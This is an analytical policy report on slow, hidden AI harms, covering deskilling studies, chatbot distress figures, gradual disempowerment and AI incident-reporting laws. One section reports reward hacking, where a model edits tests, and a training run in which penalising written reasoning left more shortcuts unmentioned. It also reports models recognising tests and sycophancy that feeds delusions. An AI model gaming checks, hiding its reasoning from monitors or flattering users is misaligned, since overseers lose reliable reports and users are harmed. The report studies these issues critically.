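Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and without it there is a 1 in 5 chance that some new use of AI will do $100 billion of harm. Research will show in two years whether the harm is real. If the government waits and the harm is real, it still pays for the rule, and society also suffers any harm that has become unavoidable by then.

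| Option | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Adopt the rule now and keep it whatever the research finds | $10 billion |
| Wait, if a fifth of the harm becomes unavoidable | $6 billion |
| Wait, if half of the harm becomes unavoidable | $12 billion |
| Adopt the rule now and drop it after two years if the use is harmless | $3.6 billion |

Dropping an unnecessary rule is the easiest option here, but governments do not always manage it, and American law does not allow it for limits on contaminants in drinking water. Rules that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce this problem, but would also give companies regular chances to block the renewal of good rules.

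The example also assumes that waiting brings an answer, but decades of waiting did not bring one for leaded petrol. Some evidence about AI may even become less reliable over time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could release a model without detecting its dangerous abilities. This strengthens the case for rules that produce evidence and against trusting any single test.

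### Comparing AI with chemicals and drugs

Miranda Bogen, an AI policy researcher, asks in an essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* She expects some AI harms to build up from small exposures, as the harms from PFAS did, among victims nobody can identify. Her example is hiring software, which can do as much damage by ranking certain applicants slightly lower every time as by rejecting an applicant outright, though the damage from lower rankings is much harder to see. Suppose such a ranking cuts someone's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. Over 20 applications, that person would expect 1.8 interviews instead of 2 and could not notice the difference. A million such people would lose 200,000 interviews.

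Bogen's comparison is most valuable on small doses. Regulators often know what a large dose does but have to guess about smaller ones. Suppose a chemical harms 1% of people at a dose of 100, and 100 million people receive a dose of 1. It harms 10,000 of them if risk is proportional to dose, but nobody if doses below 10 are safe. Bogen warns that whoever chooses the assumption can control the conclusion. In May 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. Researchers could face the same problem with chatbots if they have good data only on the heaviest users.

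Bogen admits the comparison is imperfect. The number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a small change can make one much safer or more dangerous. Restricting a system that writes text also raises questions of free expression that do not arise with industrial chemicals. A dose of AI is also hard to define, because an hour with a chatbot may teach one person maths and encourage another person's delusion, whereas a nanogram of PFOA is the same substance in everyone.

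Comparisons with drugs have a similar weakness. A Vioxx tablet sold in 2004 contained the same active ingredient as one sold in 1999, so evidence from early trials still applied, but a company can change a chatbot overnight. If a harm takes five years to appear and each model is in use for only one, the evidence will always be about a model that people have stopped using, and will help only if newer models share whatever caused the harm. Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

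Still, drug regulators have some experience with products that change. Sulfanilamide became deadly when Massengill dissolved it in a new liquid, and companies now need new evidence when they reformulate a drug. Flu vaccines change almost every year, and regulators allow new strains without another large trial. An AI regulator could require more testing for bigger changes, but someone would first have to work out which changes matter. AI developers also have an advantage over drug companies, because they can correct a model on their own servers for every user at once.

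### AI as a normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They predict that it will transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations change slowly. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse.

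*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argues that precautionary restrictions need a stronger justification than other rules, because nobody has shown that the harm will occur and the burden falls on people who have not caused it. It adds that restricting the best models would gain only a few months before freely available ones caught up. It recommends helping hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves against cyberattacks instead. The paper was a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is different from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that its developers do not foresee.

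Resilience is a good response to cyberattacks, which a hospital notices when its computers stop working, but a weaker one to slow harms, because people cannot recover from something they have not noticed. In slides about the 2025 essay, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." A year later he and Kapoor described the American government's efforts on resilience as underwhelming.

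Slow adoption is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, even if a company may need years to reorganise its work around AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Even gradual adoption does not guarantee that anyone will detect a harm early.

In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart opinions by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics see only the power, while defenders of existing professions and rules see only the obstacles. They want more people to take both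 seriously. Their chart describes this position without arguing for it, but their research plans are more concrete. They intend to measure specific benefits and harms, and to test whether AI can automate AI research. In an early test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

### Where the two sides now agree

Bommasani has moved closer to his critics. His 2024 article called for incident reporting and monitoring but gave regulators no particular role in them. By June 2025 he was joint lead writer of a report that favoured requiring companies to publish information and protecting whistleblowers and outside testers. Fei-Fei Li, Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, who co-wrote the 2024 article, also worked on the report.

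Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor then all helped write the 2026 international report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report makes no recommendations, so their work on it does not prove that they agree about policy. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay of May 2026 is better evidence, because it lists transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research as measures that both sides support. Casper and colleagues had already accepted in 2025 that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions. The remaining dispute is mostly about when a government should stop a company from releasing a model, which was the most demanding part of SB 1047.

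### Do people underweight distant AI risks?

Some researchers feared that warnings about human extinction would distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with about 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments did not show the "finite pool of worry" that Weber described among Argentine farmers.

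The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, so they cannot show the effects of years of news coverage or whether a parliament with limited time neglects one problem for another. Greater concern about immediate harms also does not prove that people underweight distant ones, because a harm that is already happening is more certain.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

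This method ranks messages against one another, so one theme must come last even if people find all six persuasive. A low rank could also mean that people doubt the risk or see no point in a petition against it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, but they did not examine either explanation in their test. Their other figures are evidence against the idea that people simply neglect the future. In their survey of five countries, 57% of people worried about AI's effect on jobs, although most of the job losses they feared had not happened. In polls, around 60% are also concerned about losing control of AI. People nevertheless ranked AI itself well below problems such as war and climate change.

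Experts gave much more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, and it fell to 12% with practical, affordable precautions.

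These figures show what the panel believed, but they are a poor basis for a forecast. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way because many are related. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow a true figure of 1% where the experts estimated 10%.

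The meaning of "catastrophe" is also uncertain, since it could be more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A 2% chance of catastrophe could mean an expected loss equivalent to 20,000 deaths or to 200, depending on which threshold the experts had in mind. These surveys cannot establish that society underweights distant AI risks, because the expected loss is so uncertain and the surveys don't measure how much effort governments and companies put into reducing those risks.

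Expert ratings are even less informative about slow harms. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 risks when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but those who rated its severity placed it twentieth. Saeri and colleagues note that the severity scale may suit sudden security threats better than gradual social change. The scale's five-year horizon would also have missed the cancers caused by DES.

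## Slow and hidden effects of AI, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have begun to measure some of the slow effects that expert ratings tend to miss. The best evidence is on skill. Several experiments have found that people who had help from AI do worse soon afterwards without it. There is much less evidence that chatbots cause delusions or dependence. The idea that AI could gradually take away people's influence over their own societies still rests almost entirely on argument.

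### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had become used to this help performed without it. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

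Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. If the whole drop is real, about 60 in every 1,000 patients went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier, and those patients had no way of knowing. Most adenomas never become cancer, and those that do typically take ten years or more. Any extra cancers would therefore appear mainly in the 2030s, in people whose examination had reassured them.

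The drop may have causes other than loss of skill. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for workload. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors find fewer adenomas when they hurry, and the clinics had not recorded how long each doctor spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections, including that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before (0.063 per patient, compared with 0.062).

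Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found on their own before it arrived. If AI helps and only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should have been higher than that earlier rate. Hurry or a change in the patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials made AI look better than it is by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

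The study shows a short-term drop at most. It ended three months after AI arrived, and nobody tested whether the doctors recovered after a few weeks without it. They may have been paying less attention rather than losing ability. A smaller decline would be hard to detect, because researchers would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a drop of two points instead of six.

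### Learning less without noticing

Randomised trials give firmer evidence, though about learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils came from about fifty classes and took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only the usual textbooks and notes. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI. The table uses the figures in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

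| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Score on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both chatbots a success. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those whose chatbot gave hints wrongly thought they had done better on the test than the others. The safeguards prevented the harm but produced no extra learning, despite the much better practice results.

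Pupils took the tests at the end of each session, so the trial cannot show whether the gap lasted. It could have widened, since later maths builds on earlier maths, or closed when the pupils revised for their exams.

Newer experiments have mostly found the same short-term effect in adults:

- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on maths and reading. AI improved their results at first. When the researchers took it away, performance fell sharply and people gave up sooner. The paper concludes that AI "erodes" these capacities, which is a strong word for something measured immediately after brief use.
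- Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, and those without it scored 67%.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so this comparison does not show that the help harmed them.

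The nearest thing to evidence of a longer effect is a study over several weeks, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). People did better with AI in each session, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over the weeks. Accuracy before help is the better measure of lasting skill, and it suggests that people failed to improve rather than that they got worse. The paper concludes that the experiments so far do not establish durable loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

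Losing a skill is also not always harmful. A doctor's unaided detection rate matters little if AI is always available and does the job better, but it matters when the system fails or someone has to check its work. A person who never learned the subject may not notice a mistake. Pupils could be affected even if they never use AI themselves. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes an experiment in Turkey with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish experiments, thinks that teachers use AI to produce lesson materials with very little input, and that the quality suffers.

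### Half a million people a week

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many of them showed signs of serious distress in their conversations.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
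| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can belong to more than one group, so adding the numbers could count some people more than once. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) note in *An Echo Chamber of One* that nobody outside the company has validated the estimates for psychosis and suicide. Because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the estimates. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users as possibly psychotic, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be mistakes.

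Even if OpenAI's figures were accurate, they would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because they do not include the background rate. About 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization, so a typical group of 800 million people would include well over 2 million with that illness alone, several times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. But most people with schizophrenia will not show signs of it to a chatbot in any particular week, so the comparison does not rule out a higher than normal rate among ChatGPT users.

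OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, 0.15%, is just as hard to interpret. In an American government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, but the survey does not report how long the planning lasted. The share of adults planning suicide in any given week would be about 0.03%, a fifth of OpenAI's figure, if each person's planning lasted one week, and about 0.16%, roughly equal to OpenAI's figure, if it lasted six. ChatGPT's users also differ from American adults in age and nationality, and many people would not tell a chatbot about such plans.

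Data from a single week also cannot show which came first. Long conversations with a chatbot may make some people ill, while others may have long conversations because they are ill and awake at night.

### How a chatbot could feed a delusion

Chatbots could plausibly make delusions worse through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and go along with what they believe. It arises because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Au Yeung and colleagues think that the user and the chatbot can reinforce each other. The user states an odd belief, the chatbot elaborates on it, and the user returns with a stronger version. In most reported cases, people began with everyday use and drifted slowly into delusion.

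In simulated conversations modelled on cases in the press, every chatbot tested went along with delusions to some degree. On average, the chatbots offered help or a warning in only about 40% of the exchanges that called for it. Larger models did no better at resisting delusions. These tests show that chatbots can encourage a delusion, but not how often a real person becomes ill as a result. The evidence from patients consists of press reports, individual case reports and some early observational data.

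Many of the people in these reports believed that a chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. Nobody could have had these delusions before chatbots existed, but that does not establish that the illness is a signature disease. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radios, televisions and computers, and a chatbot could supply the theme of an illness that would have developed anyway. Au Yeung and colleagues accept that delusions about technology are old, but argue that a technology that helps to construct them is new. They avoid the popular name "AI psychosis" for the illness itself because it implies a cause that nobody has established.

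### Loneliness and heavy use

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a randomised trial of how chatbots affect loneliness and dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues published it in 2025 as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic).

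These assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help more than text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so this result is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left the average person better or worse off.

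A much larger Gallup survey, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend, which could produce this link even if the AI friend made them feel better. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so very few can have replaced all their friends with AI.

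### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Some flaws in AI models are hidden even from their developers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. A common problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might instead change the test that checks it.

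Attempts to stop models from taking shortcuts can go wrong, as Google found in a small training run where a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the results, although the run was not part of Argon, Google's new model, or any other product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

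If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the change looks like this:

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of shortcuts the model left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. The number it mentioned at all fell by only about a tenth, so most of the 61% drop probably came from shorter or vaguer mentions.

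This happens because training strengthens whatever scores best. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 5. A shortcut that the model mentions then scores 5, less than an honest attempt, but one that it does not mention still scores 10. Training therefore favours unmentioned shortcuts, and this can happen without any intention to deceive. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring did not cover the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

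Medicare's auditors faced the same ambiguity in 2000. Improper payments appeared to have halved, but fraudsters might have learned to forge better records. In both cases the measure became less reliable because people used it to reward or punish. A developer who sees fewer alarming passages in a model's reasoning needs to check independently what the model did, for example by inspecting the code it wrote.

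In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) gave the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In its report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google also explains that it avoids training directly against its monitors. Accidental training of this kind is harder to avoid. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of its Claude Mythos model to the scoring system. The same error affected two other models, and the company took a long time to notice it. The exposure makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it does not prove that they learned to hide anything.

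Written reasoning can be incomplete for other reasons too. Anthropic built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain English and used it on Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested more than 5% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested. In most of these evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. The translations could be wrong, because the tool learns to produce text from which it can reconstruct the activity, and that text can be plausible without being true.

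This evidence comes mainly from one small run at one company. It shows that developers can lose a warning sign while their records improve, but not that a hidden shortcut has hurt anyone.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues set out a much broader worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling and without a moment at which anyone would sound the alarm. The argument has five main steps:

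1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, for example, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, which gives the government a reason to keep people healthy and employed.
2. AI will become cheaper or better than people at most work, including management and government.
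3. Competition will push companies and states to use it, because those that hold back will fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them. People will also lose ways to object, since a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers.
5. These losses will reinforce one another. Companies that run on AI can pay for laws and media that suit them, for instance, until people can no longer reverse the change.

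Countries that live on oil are a rough precedent for the first and fourth steps. Some of their governments need little from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, still has a responsive government. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer needs taxpayers. Pensioners are another counterexample, because they keep their votes and savings after they stop working, and politicians court them. But they also have the support of workers who expect to retire and want the same treatment, and that support might disappear if hardly anyone worked.

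Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will spread slowly bears on the second and third steps. Slow adoption would give voters decades to change tax and ownership laws, although societies also had decades to act on leaded petrol and were slow to do so. Another objection is that AI could strengthen people's influence. If everyone had a capable assistant that served them faithfully, citizens could scrutinise a budget or a contract as well as any lobbyist. Kulveit and his colleagues think obedient AI would not be enough to protect people's influence, because companies and states could each use it to get ahead of their rivals, and all of them would still need people less.

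The last step seems the weakest. Institutions may well neglect people they do not need, but the claim that this neglect would be permanent needs a further argument. Small doubts about each step also make the conclusion much less likely. If each step has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 59% chance. At 70% for each step, the chance is about 17%. Even 17% would be a large risk for a harm of this size, but nobody has a good way to choose between the two figures.

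Early evidence would have to separate the effects of AI from older trends. The share of American national income that goes to workers has fallen since about 2000, long before companies could replace many people with AI, so a further fall alone would be weak evidence that AI was responsible. The evidence would be stronger if the share fell fastest in the industries and countries that adopted AI first, and if governments there then became less responsive to ordinary voters. If wages fell but public services and voting rights held up, the fourth step would look doubtful.

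### Damage that adds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative path to catastrophe, in which AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. No single harm threatens civilisation, but together they weaken the institutions people rely on in an emergency, until a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse. Most discussions of AI catastrophe focus instead on a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

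How much harm accumulates depends on how quickly a society repairs it. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year, and a society collapses when the total reaches 100. If the society repairs 20% of the existing damage every year, the total levels off at 50 and the society never collapses. If it repairs only 5%, the total passes 100 in the fourteenth year. But after two years the totals are 18 and 19.5, so an observer could hardly tell which society would collapse. By the time the difference was obvious, much of the damage would be done.

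Real harms cannot be counted in units, and Kasirzadeh's argument depends on them interacting in a way that nobody has measured. Societies also learn to repair damage, and AI can help them do so as well as cause damage. Banks and email providers, for example, have become better at blocking fraud as fraudsters have improved. Her argument is strongest where AI weakens a society's ability to make repairs, for example if people stop trusting the news reports and official figures they would need to see that something had gone wrong.

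Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies similar reasoning to regulation. He argues that companies adapt to rules, so compliance can rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible. The training run at Google is a small example. But Paz offers no data, and his theory is hard to test as it stands, because if harm falls where a rule applies, he can suppose that it has moved elsewhere, and if harm rises, he can conclude that the rule has failed. To make the theory testable, he would have to specify in advance where the harm should reappear.

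Researchers could test Kasirzadeh's argument by measuring how long institutions take to recover from comparable shocks. If hospitals took longer and longer to restore their services after similar cyberattacks, or if false rumours lasted longer after each election, recovery would be slowing down. A slowdown could have other causes, such as budget cuts, so researchers would need to compare institutions that rely heavily on AI with similar ones that do not. Cyberattacks on hospitals are already common enough for researchers to start this work.

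## Finding and regulating slow AI harms, 2025 to December 2026

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain dangerous incidents. The European Union has a broader rule on reporting serious harm. The American laws are meant for sudden disasters, so a company could find that millions of its users were becoming more dependent on a chatbot and not have to report it. Researchers have proposed ways to look for slower harms, many of them borrowed from medicine, but few companies have to use them.

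### What companies have to report

The three state laws share nearly all their definitions. Under California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
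3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word.

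| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | In stages, to August 2028 |
| What triggers a report | The four kinds of incident above | The same | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
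| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened | The same as New York | 15 days for high-risk systems, in the original 2024 text |
| Covers gradual harm? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Possibly, if someone can link it to an incident or malfunction |

The deadlines allow for slow harms because they run from the day the company learns of an incident. A developer that found out in 2030 that its model had injured people in 2026 would still have to report it. The definitions are the obstacle, because a report must give the date of the incident and a gradual rise in dependence has no date.

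Even a large number of deaths might not count. If an update made a chatbot slightly more willing to agree with suicidal users, and 500 more of them died over the following year, a lawyer could argue that the update was a single incident. But the definition also requires the model to have done something on a specific list, and encouraging suicide is not on it. Under a definition like this, Merck would not have had to report the heart attacks that Vioxx caused.

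The state laws also cover only companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A companion app that runs on another company's model is exempt, although the app's design probably affects a user's risk of dependence more than the computing power behind it does. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible threshold.

Legislators narrowed California's bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's version is stricter in one respect, because a company must report once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while in California the incident must definitely have happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Reasonable belief is a better standard for hidden harms, because proof often takes years, but it applies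 only to the harms on the list.

The EU's definition suits slow harms better. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text, which defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harms such as a single death or a breach of fundamental rights law. A hiring program that ranked some applicants slightly lower because of their ethnicity could therefore qualify. But the harm must come from an "incident or malfunctioning", and a program that discriminates a little every day will seem to be working normally until somebody compares the results.

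The EU also requires makers of high-risk systems to collect and review information on how they perform after sale. An incident doesn't have to trigger this monitoring, so it could detect gradual harm if the makers look for it. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education from August 2026 to December 2027. Ordinary chatbots are usually not classed as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents, which again depends on someone identifying an incident.

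Illinois will also require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, can see unredacted documents, and must be paid the same whatever the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This is an improvement on letting companies choose what to disclose. However, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on catastrophic risk, including its own safety plan, so a company could pass every audit while its product slowly harmed its users.

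Legislators had good reason to start with disasters, since officials could not handle a report every time a chatbot made someone lonelier. But a year without reports would not be evidence that AI was doing no gradual harm. Outsiders will learn little from the reports anyway, because all three states keep them confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

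### Reports modelled on medicine and aviation

Before SB 53 passed, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a broader system of adverse event reporting. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report others. Models include the American reporting systems for vaccine reactions and for aviation safety, in which NASA collects confidential reports for the aviation regulator. A regulator would not have to list every possible harm in advance, and the system would burden companies only when something went wrong.

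Bommasani and colleagues want the reporting system to reveal unexpected harms, but they also advise starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. Reports limited to that list would cover only harms that someone has already thought of. The system can meet both aims if the list applies only to developers' compulsory reports and users can describe any problem in their own words.

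They also suggest that a developer could be excused from compulsory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would weaken the system's ability to catch slow harms, because a few weeks of testing cannot reveal what happens to people after a year of use.

The main weakness of user reports, as with drug reports, would be that people report only what they suspect. The family of a man who believes his chatbot is a god will suspect the chatbot, but a pupil who learned less maths than she would have without AI won't report it, because she doesn't know. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that people often fail to report vaccine reactions even when required to, and that reports cannot replace trials and large studies.

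Reporting systems also need staff to read the reports. The California group cites an estimate that a similar federal system for cyberattacks would cost billions of dollars over ten years, although it expects the benefits to be larger. New York will charge large developers the cost of running its AI office, which gives the office steadier income than an annual budget would.

Counts of AI incidents already exist, but they are hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These totals are not adjusted for how many people were using AI. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025, recorded incidents per user fell by about a fifth. Williams and Scurrell think the true totals are far higher, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and that may also be right.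 They also cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release, which is a poor record for products whose makers already deal with a safety regulator.

### Monitoring beyond the crisis

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that developers' testing and monitoring concentrate on acute harms, chiefly suicide and self-harm, because these are visible and can lead to lawsuits. Over weeks and months, a chatbot could also make someone dependent on it, displace human relationships or reinforce a habit of avoiding problems. No single message would look dangerous, so a filter that checks messages one at a time would miss the pattern.

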